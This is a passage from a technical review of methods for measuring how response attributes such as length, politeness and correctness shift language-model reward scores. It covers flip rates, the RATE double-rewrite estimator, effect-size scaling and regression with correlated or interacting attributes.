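Within one model and one dataset, all the attributes are tested against the same margins. If one attribute always lowers the score by 1.0 and another always lowers it by 0.6, the first can therefore never have the lower flip rate. But when effects vary from one response to the next, the ranking of two attributes can depend on the margins, even if their effects stay the same. Suppose making a response less correct lowers the score by 2.0 in one of the four comparisons and has no effect in the other three. The average effect of correctness is then 0.5, half that of politeness. With four margins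 of 1.5, correctness flips one preference and politeness flips none. With the margins in the table, correctness flips at most one preference and politeness flips two.

Huang and Zhang measured how much more often chatbots change their verdicts on dilemmas where their answers are less settled. They asked each model for a verdict 21 times on each of 240 short moral dilemmas to see how consistent its answers were. They then had a user state the opposite opinion to the model's, fairly confidently. Across ten models, this opinion raised the flip rate by about 40 percentage points more on dilemmas where the model's verdicts were fairly evenly split than on those where all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, it raised the flip rate by 92 points on the ten most evenly split dilemmas and by 26 points across all 240.

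The unanimous dilemmas still mattered, because there were so many of them. They accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that the opinion moved most. These results concern chatbots' stated verdicts, not reward scores, but the arithmetic carries over. The overall flip rate is a weighted average:

overall flip rate = Σ (share of comparisons in a margin band × flip rate in that band)

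Suppose an attribute flips 60 percent of close comparisons and 10 percent of the others. The overall flip rate would be 35 percent in a dataset where half the comparisons are close, but 20 percent where only a fifth are. Reporting the rate for each margin band would show that the model behaved the same way on both datasets. To compare different models, researchers would have to define the bands by each model's own spread of margins, since score ranges may differ between models.

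### What the flip rate measures well

The flip rate measures how often changing an attribute changes which answer the reward model prefers. When developers use a reward model to pick the better of two answers or to label pairs for training, only the order of the scores matters, so an attribute that lowers scores without changing their order has no practical effect. The flip rate also depends on how close the two scores in each pair are, which is appropriate if the test pairs resemble those the model will compare in use.

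The flip rate also doesn't depend on the scale of a model's scores. Multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change which comparisons a probe flips, and neither would any other adjustment that preserves the order of responses to each prompt. Jiang and colleagues can therefore compare models that score on different scales, and the method would work even on a model that only outputs which response it prefers.

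*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for looking at order. It alters prompts and responses from an existing benchmark in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. One alteration puts quotation marks around every text. This keeps the meaning but arguably worsens the style, so a reward model could be right to lower the score. But the alteration affects both responses equally, so the preference between them should stay the same.

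One mathematics test swapped the answer formats of the correct and incorrect responses. In the original benchmark, all the correct responses put the final answer in a box, and all the incorrect ones put it under a heading. After the swap, accuracy for some reward models fell from above 95 percent to as low as 73 percent, which suggests that these models had partly relied on the format.

A fall in accuracy can understate the number of flips. If an alteration turns 20 correct preferences into incorrect ones and 20 incorrect preferences into correct ones, accuracy does not change, although 40 preferences have flipped. *perturber* (2026) reports that replacing words with easily confused ones had almost no net effect on the accuracy of question-answering models, yet changed about fifty answers for each model. In Jiang and colleagues' method, the chosen response is the one the reward model itself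 prefers, so every flip counts in the same direction and none cancel out.

### Finding a representative comparison

Fifteen percentages give little sense of how a reward model treats an actual response. Jiang and colleagues therefore rank the attributes within each comparison and select a comparison whose ranking is close to the one for the whole dataset. A probe either flips the preference in a single comparison or does not, so a full ranking has to use how far each probe moved the score.

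This search led them to the conversation about betting on dog fights, in which two reward models preferred a ruder version of the chosen response.

A close match between rankings doesn't guarantee that a comparison is typical. Even if the attributes were ranked at random in each of 500 comparisons, the best match with the global ranking would probably have a tau between 0.5 and 0.6, because there are so many comparisons to choose from. The match also concerns only the order of the attributes, so a comparison can have a typical order and still include a reaction that the model rarely shows elsewhere, such as a preference for rudeness. Jiang and colleagues use the example to generate hypotheses, which they then test on more data.

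The 110-pair test of disrespectful wording came from this example. The table shows how often each reward model scored the disrespectful version higher. The ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals that treat the pairs as independent.

| Reward model | Disrespectful version won | Range |
|---|---|---|
| pythia | 75% | 67–83% |
| v2 | 56% | 47–65% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 30% | 21–39% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 15% | 8–22% |

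Pythia had the strongest preference for disrespectful wording, although it was not one of the two models that showed this preference in the dog-fight conversation. The result for v2 is compatible with no overall preference. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model usually penalised the wording but preferred it in about 16 of the 110 pairs. The two larger models did better than the two small ones, but they also had different training data, and four models are too few to tell whether size was the reason. All four date from 2024 or earlier.

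This test compares each altered response with its own original and counts any rise in the score, however small, as a win. Because there is no rival response, the result doesn't depend on how close the original comparison was. Bharadwaj and colleagues use the same design for their skew rate, which is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of a feature, such as jargon. The win rate shows whether a change raises or lowers scores, but not by how much. A phrase that lowers every score by 0.01 has the same win rate, 0 percent, as one that lowers every score by 5.

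### Flip rates in work from 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have used flips to study reward models, but often with a different idea of a good result. Wu and colleagues distinguish robustness, where a model's preferences stay the same under changes that should not matter, from sensitivity, where they respond to changes in meaning. The ideal flip rate for a change of answer format is 0.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) studies reward models that adapt to individual users, and in its test a high flip rate is desirable. The prompt includes examples of responses that a user preferred in the past. The researchers reverse those preferences without changing the texts, and keep only the cases in which the user should now prefer the other response. A model that follows the user's examples perfectly would therefore have a flip rate of 100 percent.

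The fifteen attributes on Jiang and colleagues' list fall between these extremes. A high flip rate is neither good nor bad in itself, because how often the preference should flip depends on the attribute. Adding a serious factual error to the better response should often flip the preference, while making that response slightly less engaging usually should not.

How researchers find their edits also affects what the flip rate means. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) repeatedly rewrote both responses until the preference reversed, so its figures measure how easily a search can find such edits, not how much any one attribute matters.

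Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, combine flips with the size of the change and use both during training. They trained reward models based on Qwen3 language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probes remove superficial features, such as headings, repetition and flattering phrases, from the response that human raters preferred, and leave the other response unchanged. Fixed rules make these edits, and automatic checks reject versions that share too few words with the original.

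For each training pair, they calculate

s = average change in margin + μ × share of probes with a negative margin

where the changes count as positive whether the margin grows or shrinks, and μ sets the importance of flips. Pairs with a high s then have less influence on training. Suppose the original margin is 0.4 and two probes change it to 0.3 and −0.2. The average change is 0.35 and the share of flips is 0.5. If μ is 0.5, s is 0.6, and the pair counts for only 40 percent of its normal weight.

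Recording both quantities avoids part of the problem with close pairs. A drop of 1.0 adds the same amount to the first term whether the original margin was 0.5 or 3.0, though it flips the preference only when the margin was 0.5. But adding the two quantities together mixes them again, and using the absolute value of each change hides whether the feature raised or lowered the score.

The second term also counts cases that aren't flips. The labels come from people, so the reward model may already prefer the response they rejected before any edit. A probe that changes nothing would then leave the margin negative and be counted as a flip. This cannot happen under Jiang and colleagues' definition, because the original margin is always positive.

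RM-Bench tests whether reward models are misled by style. On its hardest comparisons, the method raised accuracy from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for the smaller model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for the larger one. With ordinary training, the smaller model's overall accuracy was 69.0 percent. It rose to 73.1 percent when Liu and colleagues updated s throughout training, but fell to 66.4 percent when they calculated s only once, before training.

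Their explanation is that an untrained reward model has not yet formed the preferences that the probes are meant to test. The definition of a flip may also have contributed, because an untrained model should disagree with the human labels on about half of the pairs, and the formula would count most of those disagreements as flips. In either case, the flip rates of a partly trained model do not reliably predict those of the finished one, so researchers who want a profile of a later version have to score the probes again.

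## Estimating the average effect of an attribute on the score

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) directly measures how much an attribute changes a response's score, and it needs no rival response for comparison. A preference flip rate doesn't show how many points an attribute is worth, and it depends on how close the two original scores were. Reber and colleagues released RATE in October 2024 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. A language model rewrites each response to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back, and RATE compares the scores of the two rewrites.

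### Responses with and without the attribute

RATE treats an attribute as a binary variable, W, which is 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it lacks it. For an attribute that varies by degree, such as length, researchers choose a cut-off, such as a number of characters. Each response is observed with only one value of W, and the otherwise identical response with the other value is missing. For example, a long answer has no short version that is the same in every other way.

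The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference in score between the two versions over all responses. Reber and colleagues also define it separately for responses that already have the attribute (ATT, for "average treatment effect on the treated") and for those that lack it (ATU, for "untreated"):

ATT = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 1]

ATU = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | W = 0]

The ATT and ATU, like the ATE, subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it. If the attribute W is length, the ATT is the average score that long answers would lose if they were made short, and the ATU is the average score that short answers would gain if they were made long.

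These can differ a great deal. Suppose long answers would lose 0.2 points if shortened, and short ones would gain 0.6 if lengthened. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the ATE of length is 0.4. If 90 percent of the answers are long, it falls to 0.24, although the reward model is the same. The ATE therefore depends on the mix of responses as well as on the reward model.

The right effect to estimate depends on the purpose. A developer who worries that a chatbot will learn to pad its short answers needs the ATU, because it measures how much padding those answers would change their scores. The ATT is better for finding out whether a set of long answers scored high because of their length. The ATE suits a general description of the reward model, provided that the dataset resembles the responses the model will score.

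### Three ways to estimate the effect

The naive estimate is the average score of existing responses with the attribute minus the average of those without it. It also reflects any other differences between the two groups.

Rewriting avoids that problem by comparing versions of the same response to the same prompt. Let y be the original, y′ a rewrite with the attribute switched, and y″ a rewrite of y′ with the attribute switched back. The table shows what each method calculates for one response.

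| Method | Original has the attribute | Original lacks the attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(y′) | R(y′) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite | R(y″) − R(y′) | R(y′) − R(y″) |

Averaging the results for the n₁ responses that have the attribute gives the estimated ATT. Averaging those for the n₀ responses that lack it gives the estimated ATU. The ATE weights the two by their numbers:

ATE = (n₁ × ATT + n₀ × ATU) / (n₁ + n₀)

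The film review with planted typos shows why the choice of method matters. The original has the attribute, starting with a vowel, and scored −7.6. Both rewrites scored −5.6.

Single rewrite: −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

Double rewrite: −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

With the single rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower a review's score by 2 points. The double rewrite gives the right answer because it compares two texts that both have corrected spelling.

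### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite is correct on average under two main assumptions. They divide a response into the target attribute w, features z that rewriting does not change (such as the topic), and features u that it may change (such as spelling).

They assume that the score is a sum of two parts:

R = A(w, z) + B(u)

A can be any function of the attribute and the fixed features, so length might matter more on scientific topics than on others. But B, the effect of spelling and similar features, must not depend on the attribute.

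They also assume that the rewriter draws the changeable features from the same distribution, regardless of the original text and of which way it switches the attribute. For example, GPT-4o would be as likely to produce tidy formatting when it lengthens a text as when it shortens one.

For a response that starts with the attribute, the three versions have these scores:

R(y) = A(1, z) + B(u)

R(y′) = A(0, z) + B(u′)

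R(y″) = A(1, z) + B(u″)

Subtracting gives

Single rewrite: A(1, z) − A(0, z) + [B(u) − B(u′)]

Double rewrite: A(1, z) − A(0, z) + [B(u″) − B(u′)]

The difference between the A terms is the attribute's effect, and the brackets contain the error. In the double rewrite, u′ and u″ come from the same distribution, so B(u″) and B(u′) have the same mean and the bracket averages to zero. In the single rewrite, u comes from the original author and u′ from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o spells better than the author, the error has the same sign every time, and more data won't remove it.

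The double rewrite can still be wrong for any one response, since u′ and u″ may differ. The theorem is about the average across responses. If the samples are independent and the scores stay within a fixed range, the typical error of this average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so using four times as many responses halves the error.

The algebra also shows that an ATE from single rewrites can be accurate even when the ATT and ATU are not. If rewriting raises every score by 0.3, the single rewrite makes the ATT 0.3 too low and the ATU 0.3 too high. With equal numbers of responses in the two groups, these errors cancel in the ATE, so a researcher who reported only the ATE would not notice them.

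### When the errors don't cancel

The rewriter's off-target changes may depend on the direction of the rewrite. Lengthening an answer often adds facts, and shortening it often deletes them. Suppose a reward model gives half a point for each fact and ignores length. GPT-4o lengthens an answer with four facts to one with six, then shortens it to four again. The double rewrite compares the six-fact version with the final four-fact version, so it estimates the effect of length as one point when the true effect is zero. Using more responses would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

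Whether this counts as an error depends on what "longer" means. The added facts belong in the result if the aim is to predict the reward a chatbot would get by writing longer answers the way GPT-4o does, but not if the aim is to test for a preference for padding.

A rewriting prompt can control some of these changes. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o turn a vague response back into a precise one, they told it to keep roughly the same length by going into more depth on one point. This stops length from changing along with vagueness, but it also narrows the response to one point, so the number of topics still changes with the direction of the rewrite.

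A more serious failure occurs when the first rewrite removes information that the second cannot restore. In an example from Reber and colleagues, a user asked for hit songs from the early 2000s and the original answer listed five. Told to make the answer less helpful, GPT-4o wrote "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Told to make that more helpful, without seeing the user's question, it wrote a friendlier introduction that still listed no songs. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is therefore 0.043 if the first rewrite is compared with the original, but only 0.009 if it is compared with the second rewrite.

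In another example, a summary of treatments for anxiety was rewritten as "There are pills and talking." The second rewrite was a request to the user for more details about pills. The original scored 0.164, the first rewrite 0.047 and the second 0.040, so by the double-rewrite estimate, helpfulness slightly lowers the score.

These cases have a large effect on the published sample. For its eight initially helpful responses, the first rewrite lowered the mean score by 0.038 and the second raised it by only 0.001. Eight responses are too few for a reliable estimate, but when the second rewrite fails to restore the attribute, the double rewrite compares two unhelpful answers and underestimates the effect. The theorem excludes this error because it assumes that each rewrite sets the attribute to the requested value.

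The rewriter can also change a text a little more on each pass. In one published review full of typos, GPT-4o corrected only the opening sentence, which it had to rewrite anyway. If it had corrected more of the review on the second pass, y″ would have scored higher than y′ for reasons unrelated to the opening letter. The ATT would then be too high and the ATU too low, so comparing them may reveal the problem even if the ATE looks reasonable.

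The assumption that the parts of the score add together can fail even if the rewriter behaves consistently. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for headings in long answers, gives none for headings in short ones, and otherwise ignores length. If the original answers have no headings, changing only their length would not change their scores. But if GPT-4o adds headings to everything it writes, the double rewrite compares a long answer with headings to a short one with headings, and the estimated effect of length is 1 point.

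This result is correct for texts written in GPT-4o's style, but it's a different quantity from the one in the theorem. It may be more useful if the originals are forum posts by people but the reward model will mostly score chatbot responses.

### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on a real reward model's scores, so Reber and colleagues built tests in which they could predict the effect.

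One test used the film reviews, with typos planted in those that began with a vowel. The opening letter should have practically no effect on the score, but a naive comparison of reviews that begin with a vowel and reviews that don't also compares reviews with planted typos to reviews without them.

The appendix gives ArmoRM's scores for four of the reviews that began with a vowel. The first rewrite raised the score by 0.018 on average, so the single-rewrite estimate for these four is −0.018. The second rewrite changed the score by 0.0001 on average, so the double-rewrite estimate is practically zero.

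This test fits the assumptions unusually well because GPT-4o corrects spelling whether that means adding a vowel or removing one, and it can restore an opening letter perfectly. The result shows that the double rewrite works under these conditions, but it provides little evidence about attributes such as helpfulness.

In another test, the researchers replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify reviews as positive or negative, and used the probability it assigned to "positive" as the score. Because the classifier is very accurate, they assumed that lengthening a review would have almost no effect on the score.

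They then assembled eleven datasets of 9,148 reviews, each with equal numbers of long and short reviews and of positive and negative ones. In the first dataset, half of the positive reviews were long. That share rose by 5 percentage points from each dataset to the next, while the share of negative reviews that were long fell by the same amount. In the last dataset, every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

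The naive estimate of the effect of length grew as the datasets became more unbalanced. In the most unbalanced dataset, it was comparing positive reviews with negative ones. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero throughout. This is good evidence that rewriting solves the problem of correlations in the data, and that lengthening or shortening a review doesn't noticeably change its sentiment. The experiment is a weaker test of the second rewrite, because tidier formatting or spelling should have little effect on a sentiment classifier's score.

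The researchers repeated the procedure with ArmoRM and the older HelpSteer dataset. They measured the effect of helpfulness across versions of the dataset in which helpful responses were increasingly likely to be complex. They didn't know the true effect, but it should be positive and the same in every version. The naive estimate rose as the correlation grew. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant estimates, and those from the double rewrite varied less.

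A steady estimate can still be wrong. If GPT-4o often failed to restore the helpful content that it had deleted, the estimate would be too low by a similar amount in all eleven datasets, and the test would not detect the error.

### Length bias in three reward models

Reber and colleagues also measured how attributes such as length and complexity affect the scores of three reward models from 2024: FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, ArmoRM and Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B. The last was designed to remove several suspected biases of FsfairX, including a preference for longer responses.

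FsfairX had a considerable length bias by the naive estimate, but the RATE estimate was smaller. The researchers conclude that earlier evaluations may have overstated the bias because longer responses in the data also differed from shorter ones in other ways.

RATE estimates confirmed that OffsetBias had removed the remaining length bias, but there was less to remove than the naive estimate suggested, so the improvement was smaller than it had seemed. OffsetBias also newly penalised complexity. ArmoRM showed little length bias and did not penalise complexity.

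The estimated effect of length changed substantially when two rewrites were used instead of one. The published examples include ArmoRM scores for nine answers from ELI5, a dataset of plain-language explanations from Reddit. The table shows the effect of being longer, estimated from those nine answers.

| Original answers | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Five short answers | 0.026 | 0.001 |
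| Four long answers | 0.009 | 0.000 |

One of the short answers, which lists the advantages of solid-state drives with lower-case abbreviations and cramped bullet points, scored 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version had neater formatting and scored 0.174. When GPT-4o shortened that version, the new text kept the neater formatting and scored 0.163, so most of the gain did not come from length. Nine answers are too few to establish how ArmoRM treats length, but the researchers also found that the two methods gave very different results on the full dataset.

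The preference for long responses has not simply disappeared since then. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can become longer without becoming more correct. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer and an incorrect one, averaging 171 and 184 words, and then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. They measured how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one before and after the expansion. A reward model that ignored length would do equally well both times.

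None of the five did. An older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa, a 2020 language model, was no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually preferred the correct answer once it was made longer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, were overcorrected, so expanding the correct answer made them more likely to prefer the incorrect one.

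These tests are compatible with the results from RATE, because length can have a small average effect on a reward model's scores for forum answers while the model still penalises a mathematics solution that has almost tripled in length. Fein and colleagues used only one rewrite, so their result also includes the effect of any other changes the language model made when expanding the answer. The same model had written the shorter answer, so differences in its general style probably matter less than they would if people had written it.

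The complexity penalty in OffsetBias also fits a broader pattern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated superficial features that carry some information about quality, so correcting for one can make a model rely more on another. It cites a 2025 experiment in which two methods reduced the correlation between length and reward. Both methods also lowered the model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer response. These models would have appeared improved if judged only by a RATE estimate for length.

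### Cost and practical limits

Reber and colleagues paid about $60 at 2024 prices, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review, to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o. Each attribute needs its own pair of rewrites, so fifteen attributes would have cost about $900 on the same reviews, and longer responses would cost more. Someone also had to read samples of the rewrites, adjust the instructions and run them again until the results looked right.

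The rewriter received only the response, not the prompt. The researchers chose this for simplicity and note that it could be a problem for complex attributes such as helpfulness, as the missing songs show. Without the prompt, the rewriter can also remove a format that the user asked for. One original in their sample consisted of two phrases in square brackets, which probably followed instructions in the prompt. GPT-4o turned them into ordinary prose when rewriting the response in more complex language, and ArmoRM's score fell from 0.067 to 0.012.

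The second rewrite helped in that case. Without the prompt, GPT-4o did not restore the brackets, and the simpler version scored 0.019. The estimated effect of complexity was −0.006 with two rewrites and would have been −0.055 with one.

Language models with safety training may also refuse to make a response unhelpful, or make it only slightly less helpful. One summary of a Bible story still scored 0.154 after both rewrites. Such a response adds a difference of zero to the average, which pulls the estimated effect towards zero.

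Treating attributes as binary also makes the estimated effect depend on how much the rewrite changes the attribute. The instruction to make a text "longer" doesn't specify how much longer, so the estimate reflects whatever amount GPT-4o added. Doubling the length of every answer could produce twice the estimated effect of making every answer 50% longer, even with the same reward model. The researchers suggest extending the method to attributes measured by degree.

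The same procedure works for a model that outputs only which of two responses is better. Researchers can have it compare the two rewrites instead of subtracting one score from the other.

### Other ways to allow for imperfect rewrites

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (May 2026) question whether any text edit can isolate a single attribute, because an attribute has to be expressed in some particular wording and a model may react to that wording. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer to 14.9 percent of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed 14.1 percent of its answers. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

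They conclude that researchers should compare every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words. When they applied this standard to an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant. In a test on short biographies, they still found a clear gender bias in how models guessed people's occupations.

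This criticism applies more strongly to flip rates than to RATE. Random reactions to wording can flip a preference in either direction, and a flip rate counts every flip. RATE averages signed score changes, so random rises and falls tend to cancel out, and its double rewrite removes shifts common to both rewrites. But RATE still measures the effect of an attribute as a particular rewriter expresses it. Reber and colleagues accept this ambiguity as unavoidable and recommend stating in the rewrite instruction exactly what should change.

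Instead of using a second rewrite, researchers could also compare the probe with a paraphrase of the original that keeps the attribute. In the film review example, the paraphrase would correct the typos and score about −5.6, the same as the probe, so the estimated effect would again be zero. In the hit songs example, the paraphrase would keep the five songs, and the comparison would show how much the songs contribute to the reward model's score.

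The same paraphrase could be reused for every attribute, so fifteen attributes would take 16 rewrites per response instead of 30. The correction works only if paraphrasing causes the same off-target changes as the probe, which is doubtful when the probe doubles the length of a text. Yang and colleagues tested their approach on language models' answers, not on reward scores.

For some attributes, researchers can avoid using a rewriter. To measure how reward models treat uncertainty, Fein and colleagues used two fixed templates, one that states the answer directly and one that begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Nothing else differs between the two versions, so there are no off-target changes to cancel. The reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer included the uncertain phrase. This method works only for attributes that a fixed phrase can express,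 and its results may not hold for other expressions of uncertainty.

*RewardExplainer* (September 2026) guards against a different error, which is crediting a behaviour with a score increase that came from other improvements made during rewriting. It trains a language model to propose specific behaviours that might explain why one response scored higher than another. A rewriter then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. If the rewriter improved every response it edited, the score would also rise when it removed the behaviour, and the explanation would fail.

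For FsfairX, one of the reward models in that study, adding the behaviour raised the score for 65 percent of the best-performing explainer's proposals and removing it lowered the score for 59 percent, but only 48 percent passed both tests. About a quarter of the behaviours that raised the score when added failed to lower it when removed. The gap could come from a real difference between the ATU and the ATT or from faulty rewrites. Each test uses a single rewrite and checks only whether the score rose or fell, so a larger off-target change can hide a small effect of the behaviour.

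Other researchers use rewrites to train reward models. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of responses that separate content quality from length, and train the reward model on them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a language model degrade one quality of an answer and leave the rest unchanged, and describes the results as imperfect approximations of true counterfactuals. Without a second rewrite, the reward model can learn consistent off-target changes. For example, if each training pair compares an original answer with its degraded version, the rewriter's style appears only in the worse answer, and the reward model could learn to penalise that style along with the fault.

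## Comparing attributes that differ in strength, overlap and interact

A ranking based on one average per attribute doesn't show how strongly each attribute was changed, what else changed with it, or how much the effect varied between responses. Suppose a profile shows that rudeness lowers a reward model's score by 1.2 points on average and unclear wording lowers it by 0.4. This doesn't establish that politeness matters three times as much as clarity, because the rewriter may have turned courteous answers into abusive ones while making the clear ones only slightly harder to follow. The rude versions may also have lost useful content, and the averages may combine large rises on some responses with large falls on others.

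### Rewrites of different strength

Researchers could check the strength of the rewrites by having raters score politeness and clarity from 0 to 4 before and after rewriting. If politeness fell by 4 steps and clarity by 1, total effects of 1.2 points for politeness and 0.4 for clarity would become 0.3 and 0.4 points per step, so clarity would rank above politeness.

This correction assumes that every step has the same effect and that a step of politeness is comparable to a step of clarity. The two attributes have no natural common unit, but researchers can scale each one by how much it varies among ordinary responses. If the standard deviation is 0.5 steps for politeness and 1 step for clarity, a typical difference in politeness changes the score by 0.15 points and a typical difference in clarity changes it by 0.4. These figures depend on the dataset as well as the reward model.

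The wording of a rewrite instruction can also change the attribute being measured. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" response differs from asking for one that is more helpful because it provides additional relevant information. The second instruction defines helpfulness more narrowly, so its effect may differ even if both rewrites are equally strong.

With graded rewrites, researchers don't have to assume that each increase in an attribute has the same effect. The rewriter produces several versions of a response, from slightly ruder to much ruder, and researchers plot the scores against the measured rudeness to get a dose-response curve. If the original scores 2.0 and three increasingly rude versions score 1.9, 1.8 and 0.6, mild rudeness lowers the score slightly and abuse lowers it a lot. A single rewrite could have shown a drop of 0.1 or 1.4, depending on how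 rude it was.

Words such as "slightly" and "much" do not reliably measure the size of a change. In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) tested such words on Jev-1.13, a model that grades texts. They left the texts unchanged and told the model to give an attribute slightly more, more or much more weight than usual, or correspondingly less. On summaries of 100 news articles, the model's response grew steadily as the wording became stronger for length, concrete detail and formality. For repetition, the response changed direction between "slightly more" and "more".

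Yamamoto and Kuroki also included a control instruction that asked for the usual weight. Much of the change in scores was the same whether the other instructions asked for more weight or less. With the ordinary wording, this shared change was 0.89 times as large as the part that depended on which of the two they asked for. Graded rewrites need a similar control, such as a paraphrase that keeps the attribute at its original level.

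### Reward models with different scales

Correcting typos raised one of FsfairX's scores by 2 points, while removing five song titles lowered one of ArmoRM's by 0.043. These figures do not show that FsfairX is more sensitive, because the two models score on different scales. Reber and colleagues therefore compare reward models using Cohen's d, a standardised mean difference:

d = average effect / standard deviation of the scores

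An effect of 0.5 points in a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 gives a d of 0.25. An effect of 0.02 in a model with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a d of 0.4, so the effect is larger in the second model relative to the spread of its scores.

The overall standard deviation can be misleading because it includes differences between prompts, which don't affect the preferences of a model trained on pairs. If these differences double the standard deviation, d halves, although the model makes the same choices. Using the standard deviation among responses to the same prompt avoids this problem but requires several responses per prompt.

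Dividing by the standard deviation of the individual score changes would instead make the effect size depend on how consistent the effect is. An attribute that lowered every score by almost exactly 0.01 would then have an enormous effect size.

Another option is to divide the average effect by the typical margin between chosen and rejected responses. Differences between prompts do not affect this margin. If the typical margin is 1.0 points, an effect of 0.5 points would close half of it. This method assumes that the test pairs resemble the pairs the model will compare in use. If each test pair contains one excellent answer and one terrible one, the margins will be wide and every attribute will look unimportant.

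In principle, models trained with the Bradley-Terry formula share a scale, since one extra point multiplies the predicted odds of preference by about 2.7. But an overconfident model's scores are too far apart, so an extra point raises the actual odds by less than the formula implies. The formula also doesn't apply to models trained on ratings of individual responses.

Some differences in magnitude between reward models are not due to scale. For rejected responses in the helpful data, Jiang and colleagues found that their three reward models ranked the attributes in much the same order, but v1 was slightly more sensitive overall and pythia slightly less. Flip rates do not depend on the scale of the scores, so relative to the spread of its scores, v1 must have had either larger score changes or narrower margins. Expressing the changes and margins in within-prompt standard deviations would show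 which it was.

None of these adjustments changes how attributes rank within one reward model, because each divides every effect by the same number. If the rude rewrites were stronger than the unclear ones, politeness will still rank too high after standardisation.

### Overlapping attributes

Longer rewrites usually add information, so the measured effects of informativeness and length both include some of the same score change. Adding the two effects would count that change twice.

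Regression tries to separate the two using existing responses. Researchers measure both attributes in each response and find the coefficients that best predict the score:

score = a + b₁ × informativeness + b₂ × length + error

*SEAL* (2024) applies this method to yes-or-no features of the texts in a preference dataset. It interprets each coefficient as the number of points a feature adds when the other features stay the same.

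Regression can separate informativeness from length only if the dataset includes enough long responses with little information and short ones with a lot. The number of responses needed for a given precision grows in proportion to

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two attributes. In *HelpSteer2*, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94, so separating them would take almost nine times as many responses as if they were uncorrelated. If two attributes always changed together in fixed proportion, no amount of data would be enough.

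Measurement error also distorts the comparison, because a computer can count words exactly but ratings of informativeness are noisy. Suppose informativeness adds 1 point per standard deviation, length adds nothing, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. If the noise in the ratings has half the variance of true informativeness, the regression gives informativeness a coefficient of 0.42 and length one of 0.47. Length gets a positive coefficient because it helps predict the variation in informativeness that the ratings miss, and a larger dataset would not remove this error.

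In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used regression on a much larger scale. They had 21 language models judge 50,013 pairs of responses, choosing the better response overall and comparing the two on 87 attributes. A regression for each judge then predicted its overall choices from its attribute comparisons, with an average accuracy of 82 percent. Weights fitted separately on two halves of the data were very similar.

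This consistency doesn't show that the weights are causal. If longer responses are also more informative in both halves, the regression can produce the same error in both. A judge's overall opinion may also influence its attribute comparisons. To check whether differences between judges came from those comparisons, Cao and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same comparisons for every judge. The weights still differed, so the judges probably have different priorities, even if the individual weights are not exact.

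The same regression gives better evidence when researchers set the attributes themselves than when they use existing responses, where correlations between attributes make it unreliable. In a factorial survey experiment, researchers build short descriptions from different combinations of attributes and ask people to rate them. Because they choose the combinations, they can keep the attributes uncorrelated, so each coefficient estimates how the rating would change if only that attribute changed. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) uses this design to compare bias in people and language models.

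For a reward model, the equivalent is to lengthen a response without adding facts, or to add facts and cut other words to keep the length the same. Researchers can't vary attributes separately in this way if they overlap by definition, as helpfulness and relevance do. They can either redefine such attributes or report their combined effect.

### When one attribute changes the effect of another

Even attributes that vary independently can affect the score in ways that averages hide. Suppose half of a set of answers are correct (C = 1) and half incorrect (C = 0). Independently of this, half are detailed (D = 1) and half brief (D = 0). A reward model gives each answer the score

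R = 2C + D(2C − 1)

| | Brief | Detailed | Effect of adding detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Correct | 2 | 3 | +1 |

Suppose a reward model adds a point for detail when an answer is correct and subtracts a point for it when the answer is incorrect. This may be sensible, since a detailed wrong answer can mislead people more. Across equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the average effect of detail is zero, even though it changes every score. A profile of average effects would wrongly suggest that detail has no effect.

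If researchers also recorded how much the effect varied, they would see some scores rise by 1 point and others fall by 1 point. This would show that detail matters, but not why its effect changes sign. Sorting the answers by correctness would suggest an explanation, but the correct answers might also be clearer or come from a better chatbot.

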